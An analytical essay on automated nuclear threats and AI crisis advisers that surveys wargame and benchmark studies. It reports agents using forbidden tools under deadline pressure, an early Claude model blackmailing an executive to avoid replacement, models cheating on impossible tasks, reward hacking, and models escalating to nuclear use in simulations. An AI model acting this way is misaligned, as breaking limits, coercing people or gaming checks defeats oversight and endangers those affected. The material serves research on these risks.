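If fear makes leaders back down, a government could gain an advantage by taking its own fear out of the decision. Schelling imagined a "little black box" that would retaliate automatically. According to an article in War on the Rocks, an enemy has less reason to test the other side's nerve when the response is more automatic. The Soviet Union came close to building such a box with its Dead Hand system, but left the decision to launch to a person. If the system detected signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and the leadership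 could no longer communicate, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker.

In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more believable. They asked British participants to imagine that Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. All of them read a vague Russian warning against using missiles or strike aircraft to help Estonia, then an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In one version of the threat, Russia's president kept control of the launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft. Participants estimated the chance that Russia would carry out the threat and said whether they would support defying it.

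Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment on two samples of the public and one sample of members of Parliament (MPs). The table compares the automated threat with the human-controlled one.

| | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | About the same (39.1 against 38.5 percent) |
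| Willingness to defy the threat | Lower (20 percent strongly opposed defying it, against 10.9 percent) | No significant difference | Lower (support fell by about 9 points) |
| Perceived risk of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (28.2 against 26.3 percent) |

In the 2023 version, participants learned that a computer, rather than President Putin, would make the final decision. The later versions left that sentence out, which made the two threats more alike. This may explain why the effect on the public's willingness to defy the threat became too small to detect reliably.

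Automation made the MPs more willing to give way, but it did not make them think a nuclear attack more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a machine was in charge, since nobody can bargain with it. An automated threat may also give politicians a better excuse for backing down. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. The MPs also thought nuclear use much less likely than the public did, which is a reason to be cautious about applying surveys of the public to leaders.

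In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call the effects "meaningful but modest" and advise NATO countries against automating launches. A government would also have trouble proving that it had given up control, because it could not safely show its software to the enemy and could get some of the benefit by bluffing. An AI Frontiers article, *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, confidently predicts that AI will not start a nuclear war soon.

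An automated threat is believable because nobody can call off the launch, but that also means nobody can stop it when the sensors are wrong, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged them to be in 1983. Suppose such a system has a 1-in-10,000 chance (an invented figure) of launching by mistake each day. The chance of a mistaken launch is about 0.13 percent over a 13-day crisis. It rises to about 3.6 percent if the government leaves the system on for a year, perhaps because switching it off would look weak. If the rival automates its own threat in response, a mistake on either side could destroy both.

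### A calm, confident and wrong assessment

AI decision-support tools leave the launch decision to people, so they would affect a leader's fear less directly. Suppose that in the second week of a naval stand-off, a president's navy wants to sink a rival warship. The president is frightened and puts the chance that this would lead to nuclear war at 20 percent. The president would accept a risk of at most 5 percent to avoid backing down, and so offers a compromise.

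Before the offer goes out, an AI tool reports with high confidence that the rival will protest but not retaliate and that the chance of nuclear war is 2 percent. The estimate is wrong. The tool's data cover many past incidents at sea, but none in which the rival feared losing its missile submarines, as it does now. Nothing in the report reveals this gap. An analyst with doubts might hesitate or ask for another day, but the tool writes as smoothly here as it does about fuel supplies. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns of this kind of false confidence in the information that reaches leaders. Psychologists describe an "illusion of validity", in which people trust a judgment because the story behind it is coherent. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* lists it among the biases that authoritarian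 leaders are especially free to act on.

Supporters of the tools can reply that the president is still afraid and can reject the tool's advice. If the president takes a weighted average of the two estimates, the result falls below 5 percent only if the tool's estimate gets more than 83 percent of the weight, which would take a great deal of trust. But if the president had started at 8 percent, the tool's estimate would need only half the weight. The reply is therefore weaker when the leader is less frightened and already close to undecided.

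It also assumes the assessment leaves the fear itself unchanged. If uncertainty feeds fear, as Lerner and Keltner's work suggests, a confident forecast could reduce the fear as well as compete with it. The crisis workshop that Pogrebna and Paul describe offers some evidence. Groups worked through the same crisis three times: without new technology, then with AI-generated misinformation and cyberattacks, and finally with added AI warnings about possible bias. Some participants reported that "the AI gave us confidence", while others objected that they did not know what the system was trying to achieve. Participants generally trusted the AI when it agreed with them and dismissed it when it did not.

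If that pattern held, the frightened president would probably dismiss the reassuring forecast, as the reply predicts. But advisers who already wanted to sink the ship would welcome it and could use it against the president. The workshop cannot show how real fear would change this, because its participants were in no danger. Researchers could test it by frightening some of the players in a crisis game, giving half of them a confident but wrong forecast, and measuring their fear and decisions.

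Kennedy's experience supports part of the reply. On October 19, 1962, General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, urged Kennedy to bomb Cuba and told him the Soviet Union would not retaliate. Kennedy did not believe him and went ahead with the blockade. But Kennedy knew LeMay and could discount his views, and he had days to hear from other people.

Fear was less help against factual errors. American intelligence analysts estimated that there were about 10,000 Soviet troops in Cuba, but there were roughly 42,000. The analysts also did not know that the troops had about 100 nuclear warheads for short-range weapons, which they might have used against an invasion. Kennedy's fear made him doubt an optimistic forecast, but it gave him no way to tell that the troop count was wrong. AI tools that sort and summarize intelligence supply many factual claims like this, which even a frightened leader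 may have no reason to question.

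## Whether AI models stay calm in simulated crises

The second premise in the case for AI tools is that they don't feel fear or fatigue, or that they relieve people of them. The claim about fatigue seems right for a language model, which has no body to exhaust and runs the same software for its thousandth answer of the night as for its first. But its answers depend on its input, which changes in a crisis as messages become more urgent, deadlines appear and reports pile up. If these changes alter its advice while the facts stay the same, users get some of the unsteadiness they hoped to avoid, whether or not the model feels anything.

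Researchers can test whether AI models stay calm in a simulated crisis without settling whether the models have feelings. They give a model the same problem with and without added pressure and compare the answers. But pressure sometimes changes the problem itself. A minister with one hour left should often decide differently from a minister with a week, so a different answer under pressure is not always worse.

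### Deadlines, emotional wording and long inputs

AI agents break rules more often under pressure. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) gave models simulated tasks, with a safe tool and a dangerous one for completing them. The instructions forbade the dangerous tool, which could be, for example, a command that forcibly gains higher access rights on a computer. The safe tool always returned an error, and the researchers then sent up to 12 increasingly urgent messages. In the time-pressure version, the deadline shrank from more than six months to less than an hour, and the messages progressed from automated notices to messages from executives and board members. Other versions used pressures such as financial losses or threats to replace the model.

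By the end of the messages, the models had used the forbidden tool in an average of 46.9 percent of scenarios, ranging from 10.5 percent for OpenAI's o3 to 79 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The average under low pressure was 18.6 percent, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Cheat When Operational Pressure Mounts, Research Shows*. When asked whether they could use the tool, the models answered correctly more than 99 percent of the time, so ignorance of the rules does not explain the difference.

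Part of the increase may have nothing to do with urgency. A run counted as a failure if the model used the forbidden tool even once. In a run with all the messages, the model had up to 156 turns instead of 12, and the safe tool failed every time. A control group that received neutral messages for just as long would separate the effect of pressure from the effect of repeated failure. Small changes in wording also had a large effect. When the researchers gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name but kept the warnings about it, the failure rate for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8 to 59.3 percent.

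Better reasoning may not help models stay calm in a crisis. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang found that agents gave up safety rules when they could not reach a goal while following them, and that models with stronger reasoning did so sooner because they wrote justifications for breaking the rules. A planning tool could face a similar conflict if every option within the rules of engagement kept failing to meet a commander's goal.

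Emotional wording affects what a model writes next. In 2025 Ziv Ben-Zion and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 fill in a standard anxiety questionnaire, scored from 20 to 80. Its average score rose from about 31 to about 68 after it read accounts of traumatic events, then fell to about 44 after it read written relaxation exercises. A questionnaire does not measure decisions, though, and a model that continues a frightening text in a frightened tone might still calculate a missile's range correctly.

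The effect of long inputs is the closest thing a language model has to fatigue. Also in 2025, Kelly Hong and colleagues at the software company Chroma tested 18 models on simple tasks, such as finding a fact or copying out a string of words, and found that the models became less reliable as the inputs grew. An assistant that has taken in two weeks of crisis reports may therefore miss something it would have found on the first day. This is easier to remedy than human fatigue because the cause is the amount of text rather than the hours worked. Staff can start a new session with a shorter input, provided it still contains the information the assistant needs.

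### Emotion-like patterns inside a model

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic looked inside the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for patterns that work like emotions. They had the model write short stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions, such as calm or desperation. As a model processes text, it represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers over all the stories about one emotion, then subtracted the average across emotions. The result, which they call an emotion vector, captures what distinguishes the stories about that emotion from the rest.

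The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, researchers changed only the dose of a painkiller that a user reported taking. As the dose rose from safe to life-threatening, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active.

To test whether the vectors affect behavior, the researchers added them to the model's internal numbers as it ran, a method called steering. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), which summarizes the research, describes a test in which the model acted as a company's email assistant and read emails showing that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. An early version of the model resorted to blackmail in 22 percent of runs across a set of such scenarios, though the released version rarely did. Steering the early version towards desperation raised its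 blackmail rate, and steering it towards calm lowered the rate. Even without steering, the "desperate" vector spiked as the model wrote that only seven minutes remained. The vector also rose with each failed attempt at an impossible programming task, and steering towards desperation made the model cheat more often.

In some runs, steering towards desperation produced more cheating, while the written reasoning stayed composed and methodical, with no sign of emotion. An officer therefore cannot conclude from a tool's even tone that pressure has not affected its advice. Turning down the "nervous" vector also led to more blackmail, so weakening something that resembles fear can make a model less cautious, just as reducing fear can make people less cautious.

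As Sofroniew and colleagues state, none of this shows that the model feels desperate. They also found no lasting mood. The vectors mostly reflect the passage the model is currently reading or writing, although earlier passages remain in its input and can still influence the model.

Critics question how much the vectors reveal even about the model's concepts. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reproduced much of the evidence with static word vectors, far simpler lists of numbers that record which words tend to occur together. That weakens the claim that the model has an abstract concept of desperation but does not explain the results of steering. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that steering proves less than it seems to, because a model will use patterns of human emotion to predict human writing.

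Even this modest interpretation is a reason for concern about using models for crisis advice. People who write about desperate situations often describe desperate acts, and a model can reproduce that connection without feeling anything. The experiments tested only blackmail and programming in one model, so they do not show how strongly a model would reproduce it in a military assessment.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

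In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models play fictional countries over 14 simulated days. All five were prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation, which in rare cases ended in the use of nuclear weapons. The most aggressive was a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on people's ratings of its answers. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to language models. The models' choices were broadly similar to the experts', but they could be more aggressive and shifted when details of the scenario changed. Telling a model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

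Payne (2026) ran longer games in *AI Arms and Influence*, with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash playing the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. State Alpha had more warheads and better technology, while State Beta had a much larger army. The states' profiles were loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They also gave the leaders personalities, and Beta's leader was unpredictable and willing to take risks. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

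In each turn, both players assessed the situation and forecast the other's move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose from 30 descriptions of actions, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne gave each action a value between −95 and 1,000, which the models could not see. The player who chose the higher-valued action gained territory in proportion to the difference in value, and a lead of five points won the game outright.

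The game also included accidents. When a player chose an action at one of the nuclear levels, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the program would raise it by one to three steps. Only that player learned that the increase was an accident.

The table shows how often each model reached four levels in its 14 appearances, with games against itself counted twice.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
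|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signaling, such as an alert (125 or higher) | 100 percent | 100 percent | 93 percent |
| Limited nuclear use or higher (450 or higher) | 86 percent | 79 percent | 64 percent |
| Threat to strike cities or higher (850 or higher) | 64 percent | 29 percent | 36 percent |
| Strategic nuclear war (1,000) | 0 percent | 7 percent | 14 percent, both times by accident |

Payne reports that 95 percent of games involved the use of tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for military targets. That figure may be somewhat too high, because it may count some threats as use. Payne's scale assigns 450 to a strike on a military target and 850 to a threat to destroy cities, so a player who only made the threat would still have passed 450. Payne mentions three cases in which players threatened cities before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

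Full nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, by the fourth turn of a game whose opening text warned that the enemy was about to strike first. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose lower levels, 725 and 950, but the accident rule raised both to 1,000. GPT-5.2 had described its choice of 725 as limited to military targets.

Nuclear moves seldom made the other side back down. After actions at 450 or higher, the opponent de-escalated in 14 to 18 percent of cases, depending on how Payne counted them. After an accidental escalation, players sometimes planned to exploit the opponent's belief that it had been deliberate. In one game, Gemini wrote that it would use its new reputation for taking risks to secure its territorial gains. A human government might do the same, but in a real crisis it would also have a strong reason to explain the accident quickly.

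### What deadlines changed in Payne's games

Nine of the games had no deadline except a general limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the side that held more territory at the deadline would win. All but one of these 12 games ended in an outright win, and half were over well before the deadline. GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. It reached the level of nuclear use in all of them, compared with 17 percent of its games without one. The median of its highest level in each game was 900 with a deadline and 175 without. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. On the last turn of a contest over minerals, it reasoned that the alternative to nuclear use was "certain strategic defeat", used a nuclear weapon and won.

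With a deadline, GPT-5.2's average action rose from 78 to 200, while Claude's rose only from 187 to 198 and Gemini's fell from 183 to 180. Claude won far fewer games with a deadline, largely because GPT-5.2 now fought back. The games without deadlines would not have shown a buyer which model would change most, since GPT-5.2 looked the safest in them.

The other models also failed to predict the change. In one game, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would stay with conventional forces because it had so often made threats and then held back. GPT-5.2 launched its nuclear campaign that same turn. Gemini's forecast was reasonable given the earlier turns, but in those turns GPT-5.2 still had time to recover.

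The rules of the game can explain much of the change in GPT-5.2's behavior as time ran out, which might otherwise look like panic. A player who was behind on the last turn was certain to lose unless it escalated, and nuclear war destroyed forces but did not count as a worse result than losing the territory. Under the formula p > C/W, a leader should back down when the risk of war (p) exceeds the loss from backing down (C) divided by the loss from war (W). On the last turn the two losses were about equal, so C/W was roughly 1. Almost no risk of war was then high enough to justify backing down, and even a perfectly calm player might have escalated.

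The games with deadlines also had more alarming scenario texts. One said that hesitation meant total annihilation. Another mentioned the taboo on nuclear weapons and added that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was the destruction of the nation. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario. To isolate it, a researcher would have to run the same scenario and change only the number of turns.

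No player chose any of the eight available concessions. The mildest action any player took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which happened in 6.9 percent of cases. Payne calls the absence of concessions puzzling and suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in, or that they saw any concession as ruinous for their reputation. Several scenario texts encouraged the second view with warnings that weakness would bring a wave of defections or new challenges. One side's gain in the game was also always the other's loss, so players could not offer a deal that left both better off, like the one that ended the Cuban missile crisis.

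Payne also suggests that the models crossed the nuclear threshold so readily because they lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev. The games cannot test that idea because no people played them for comparison.

### Models as advisers on nuclear questions

Officials use AI tools for advice, but Payne's models played the leaders themselves. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested what models recommend. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 of which concerned a crisis or conflict. In those 76, the models could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The researchers varied which country was making the decision and asked eight models every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

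The models were much more restrained than in Payne's games. In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for the Chinese model GLM. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats rather than use. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, but in only 1.9 percent of its answers. It also recommended no escalation at all more often than any other model, in 58 percent of its answers.

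The same model often gave different answers to the same question, and all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the crisis prompts. As a rough guide, a model that picks its preferred option 85 percent of the time will pick it five times in a row about 44 percent of the time (0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44). An officer who asks once would not know whether the answer was the usual one. Some of this variation arose because the researchers shuffled the options each time and used a high "temperature", a setting that makes a model's output more random.

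Three of the eight models chose nuclear options more often when the researchers added two sentences to the prompt, the first stating that the country's survival was at stake and the second mentioning a nuclear strike as a possible response. The sentences always appeared together, so the increase may be due to the threat, the suggestion or both. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. That could be a realistic judgment about a state with weak conventional forces or a stereotype from the training data, and the benchmark has no correct answers to show which.

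The language of the prompt can matter even more than the mention of a threat. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a fictional country, Alpha, on the last of ten rounds of a contest with its rival, Beta. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, and a launch would destroy Beta and win the game with no chance of retaliation. Touchent stressed in the prompt that Alpha's leaders expected to win, and did not mention civilians or morality. Each model received the prompt 30 times per scenario in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. The table shows how often five of the models launched in English and in Japanese.

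| Model | Alpha is losing badly | The two sides are level | Alpha is winning easily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 → 90 percent | 93 → 17 percent | 40 → 0 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 → 43 percent | 0 → 0 percent | 0 → 0 percent |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 → 0 percent | 33 → 0 percent | 7 → 0 percent |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100 → 100 percent | 100 → 100 percent | 53 → 13 percent |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 → 100 percent | 100 → 93 percent | 100 → 97 percent |

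Japanese reduced launches only among models that already hesitated in English. The other four models, like GPT-5.2, usually launched in both languages. Other languages sometimes increased launches. When Alpha was winning easily, Gemini Pro launched in 53 percent of English runs but in all French and Portuguese runs.

Touchent then varied the language of the prompt and the language of the reasoning separately, using Claude Sonnet and the scenario in which Alpha was winning easily. Given an English prompt, Sonnet launched in 93 percent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt and English reasoning, it launched in 80 percent, so the language of the reasoning mattered more than that of the prompt. A poor translation of the prompt is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between languages. Surprisingly, the instruction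 to reason in English also had an effect on its own, since Sonnet had launched in only 40 percent of English runs without it.

Sonnet's reasoning in Japanese often included moral costs and human lives, which were not in the prompt. In the English runs of the same scenario, Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 runs where its reasoning used moral words and in 11 of the 17 where it did not, though the words may accompany the decision without causing it. Touchent thinks Japanese writing about the atomic bombings may have shaped the training data, which is plausible, but Hiroshima and Nagasaki did not appear in any model's output. Whatever the explanation, American and Japanese officers could put the same question to the same model during a joint operation, each in their own language, and receive different advice.

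GPT-5.2 was tested in all three studies. It launched in at least 93 percent of Touchent's runs in every language, but in the benchmark no model recommended nuclear use in more than 1.9 percent of its answers. In Payne's games it was either the most restrained player or a very aggressive one, depending on the deadline. The goal and rules researchers gave the model evidently mattered more than any fixed disposition towards nuclear weapons. A single score for a model's aggressiveness is therefore of little use unless the test resembles the way officials will use the model.

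### How far instructions can reduce escalation

Wording can also make a model less aggressive. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of Rivera's game with a small model, Mistral-7B, and tried simple changes. They ran the game ten times with each change and scored each action from −2, for steps such as opening peace talks, to 60, for nuclear escalation.

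| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | n/a |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38 percent |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48 percent |
| Instruction to balance goals against risks | 4.61 | 28 percent |
| Instruction to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57 percent |

The two instructions asked the model to write out its private thoughts on the subject before it acted. Adding fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800 was enough to produce the effect. A short summary of research on escalation had a much smaller effect, a reduction of about 8 percent. The countries took roughly six nuclear actions over the ten runs with the unchanged prompt, and none with the instruction to consider de-escalation.

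Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They chose a small model with little safety training as a hard test. Their results show that some of the aggression in earlier games came from careless settings, but escalation still grew over the 14 days in every version, though more slowly. They tested only one model and a peaceful starting situation, so their results don't show whether the instruction would still work when a rival attacks or a deadline is near.

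The score also does not show whether a country achieved its goals. An adviser that always recommends restraint would get an excellent score, but a rival might learn to take advantage of it. That happened to GPT-5.2 in Payne's games without deadlines, where it held back predictably and the other models took its territory. Lowering a model's temperature makes its answers more consistent, but it can then give the same wrong answer every time.

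The premise that AI tools are free of fear and fatigue is therefore only partly true. A language model does not get tired, and good instructions can make its advice more restrained. But its steadiness depends on the model, the settings and the wording of the question, and the person writing the question may be under pressure. If a frightened officer types that the country's survival is at stake and asks for strike options, that fear can influence the tool's answer.

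### Games with human players

In practice a person would read the model's advice and might reject it, so tests of the model alone show only part of the risk. Wargames with human players can show more of it. In 2020 the think tank RAND published the results of a wargame about a confrontation in East Asia in which the forces relied heavily on autonomous systems. The speed of these systems led to escalation that the players had not intended, a danger that tests of a model's advice would miss. To signal resolve, players also changed how much autonomy they gave their machines.

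Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs wargames at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, has found signs that players are overconfident in new technology, as in the game with the untested cyber weapon. She also worked on Lamparth's comparison of experts and language models, in which the human teams could use a new AI-enabled weapon. But the technology in both games was a weapon, and players may treat a weapon differently from an assistant that summarizes reports or drafts options.

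A more direct test of decision support would put teams through the same crisis, some with a language model as an adviser and others with an ordinary staff. Half of each group would play under a tight deadline. If the teams with the model made fewer mistakes and the deadline hurt them less, that would support the case for AI tools, even if the model's own answers varied. If the model's advice became more aggressive under the deadline and the players followed it, that would weaken the case.

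Such a game would still lack real stakes. This is a serious limitation for human players, because nobody dies if they choose badly and few will be truly afraid. A model has nothing to lose in a real war either, but it may respond to signs that it is in a game. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. The launch rates in that study therefore probably exaggerate how often the same models would recommend a launch to someone who described a real crisis.

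The results also go out of date quickly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since Payne's games, and these may be more or less restrained than the ones tested. Because the Pentagon has a 30-day rule for adopting new models, it would have to repeat these tests with every release, using its officers' actual instructions and settings, to know how its tools respond to pressure.

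## How automated systems fail in ways nobody foresaw

Tests find only the failures that testers think to look for. Critics of AI tools start from this problem and argue that crises tend to expose the failures that tests miss.

### What testing can measure

A known error rate measures how often a familiar mistake happens under familiar conditions. American missile warning systems produced familiar errors long before AI. Their satellites look for the infrared glow of rocket engines, and other events on the ground and in the atmosphere can look similar. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), records 1,544 routine conferences in 1979, about four a day, at which duty officers dealt with harmless signals or sensor adjustments. Officers held another 78 to evaluate possible threats.

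Even a familiar kind of error could cause alarm in Washington. On October 3, 1979, a radar misidentified a falling piece of a rocket as a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. The Pentagon phoned Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, at 4 a.m. Odom found the call "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes left, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

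An unforeseen failure is a kind of error that designers and testers did not expect, so no measured error rate covers it. Until June 1980, NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that warns of missile attacks, kept no records of how often its computers and communications equipment produced false data. Its spokesmen thought this might happen two or three times a year.

More testing helps less than it seems to. If a tool passes 3,000 tests without an error, statisticians can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below about 1 in 1,000 (three divided by the number of tests). But this holds only if the tests are a fair sample of the conditions in which people will use the tool. Another 3,000 error-free tests of the same kind would lower the limit to about 1 in 2,000, but would not show how the tool handles an input that none of the 6,000 tests contained.

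NTI argues that nuclear safety reviews have assumed that engineers can adequately test a technology, and that this may not be true of AI. The concern is most serious for language models, because they accept any text and testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

### Kinds of unforeseen failure

AI systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data. In 2021 Daniel Simpson, a US Air Force general, described an experimental program for finding missiles in sensor data. Its developers had trained it to find a single missile viewed at an angle. When they gave it data on several missiles viewed from almost directly above, it was right only about 25 percent of the time, though it estimated its accuracy at 90 percent. A rival that parks its launchers in a new formation could cause such a failure unintentionally.

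Developers can also specify a goal wrongly. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, which players earn by hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would require finishing the race. Instead, the program steered the boat in circles in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat repeatedly crashed and caught fire, but the program scored about 20 percent more than human players. Similarly, a planning tool that scores options by the damage to enemy air defenses would favor strikes on radars, even if the enemy needed those radars to see that no nuclear attack was coming.

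Language models can produce false statements that read like facts. In 2023 two New York lawyers submitted a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When one of them asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, it answered yes. This weakness is now well known, but users still cannot predict which sentence in a report will be false.

An enemy can deliberately deceive an AI system. In the book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes a test of a system for detecting people. Engineers had spent six days training it on US Marines walking around. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to approach it undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 meters, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed up as a fir tree. An enemy looks for the gaps that testers missed, so tests without an opponent probably underestimate the error rate. According to SIPRI,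 attackers could also extract secrets from a military AI model or disable it just when commanders need it.

A common-cause failure happens when several safeguards or systems fail at once because they share a flaw or a source. Suppose two headquarters use independent tools that each get 1 case in 100 wrong. Both will be wrong in only 1 case in 10,000. If they use the same model, both could be wrong in 1 case in 100, and their agreement would add no evidence.

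Different AI models often make the same mistakes, so using several of them helps less than one might expect. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models tended to share mistakes even when different companies had built them. The Pentagon's eight AI suppliers therefore provide less protection than they would if their models' errors were unrelated.

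### The test data of November 1979

On November 9, 1979, NORAD's screens in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. It was a simulation that engineers had been using to test NORAD's new computer system, and it had somehow entered the live warning display. The system then automatically sent the warning to command centers in the United States, Canada and Britain, as its designers had intended.

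Many accounts, including the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, blame the failure on a technician who loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the wrong-tape story a distortion. In March 1980 NORAD's commander was still unsure whether a person, the computer or both had caused the failure, and engineers could never reproduce it.

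Nobody foresaw the exact failure, but NORAD officials already knew that testing on the live system was dangerous. They had asked for a separate test computer but had not received the money for one.

In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded an explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown had written for President Carter. Officers caught the error because the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, also received data directly from the sensors. NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the radars were working normally and detected none, and the satellites showed no launches. Officers noticed the contradictions within 60 seconds and concluded in less than six minutes that the attack was not real.

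Ten fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off during the alarm, but the president was not on board. Kimball (2019) writes that American bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level. Brown had better information, but he also had a reason to reassure the president.

Brown also told Carter that new rules on connecting the test computer had made a recurrence impossible. Less than four months later, test data twice entered the system as real data, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On March 5, 1980, a radar's computer treated a simulated target as a real one. The next day, an operator at a ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. Staff recognized both errors at once, on March 6 partly because everyone involved had known about the test for three days.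 NORAD later moved its testing to a separate $16 million facility.

### The faulty chip of June 1980

The next serious false alarm began at 2:26 a.m. Washington time on June 3, 1980. The timeline comes from Hart and Goldwater and from *False Missile Alert* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1980), another of Brown's reports to Carter.

| Time after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows two missiles launched from submarines |
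| 18 seconds | The number rises, and soon reaches 200 |
| Less than 2 minutes | SAC orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 minutes | SAC's screen shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 minutes | The Pentagon's screen begins to show 200 missiles, and later 220 that have already landed |
| 32 minutes | Officers end their emergency conference |
| 33 minutes | SAC ends its alert |

The cause was a faulty 46-cent chip in equipment that prepared NORAD's outgoing messages. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These had the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos, so 000 could become 002 or 200.

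The designers meant the messages to reveal a broken connection and did not foresee that a faulty part could turn them into an attack warning. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and showed nothing unusual. Its staff could not see the error because they had no display of what they were sending to others.

Officers gave Hart and Goldwater three reasons for doubting the warning. The sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts saw different numbers. If the chip had sent the same plausible numbers to every command post, the only remaining reason for doubt would have been that the sensors had detected no missiles.

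All the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, but the response continued. In the Pacific, an airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether the confused officers could have recognized a real attack if one had followed the false data.

Engineers then changed the software to catch a repeat of the error. On June 6 NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The false missiles reappeared, the new software failed to stop them, and SAC's crews started their engines again during an alert that lasted 17 minutes. In July Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected chip fail again. NORAD later made more thorough repairs, changing the format of the test messages and adding a display of everything it sent out. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions,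 they should compare NORAD's warnings with the sensor data before alerting crews.

One of these false alarms nearly reached Carter. Robert Gates, a White House official at the time, later wrote that Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, and called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no attack. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, and Kimball dates it to June 3, 1980. The hour fits June, but Gates wrote that exercise tapes caused the alarm, which fits November.

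Hart and Goldwater insisted that the United States had not been close to starting a nuclear war in June. That seems right, because starting bombers' engines is many steps away from an attack.

### Stanislav Petrov and the Soviet satellite alarm of 1983

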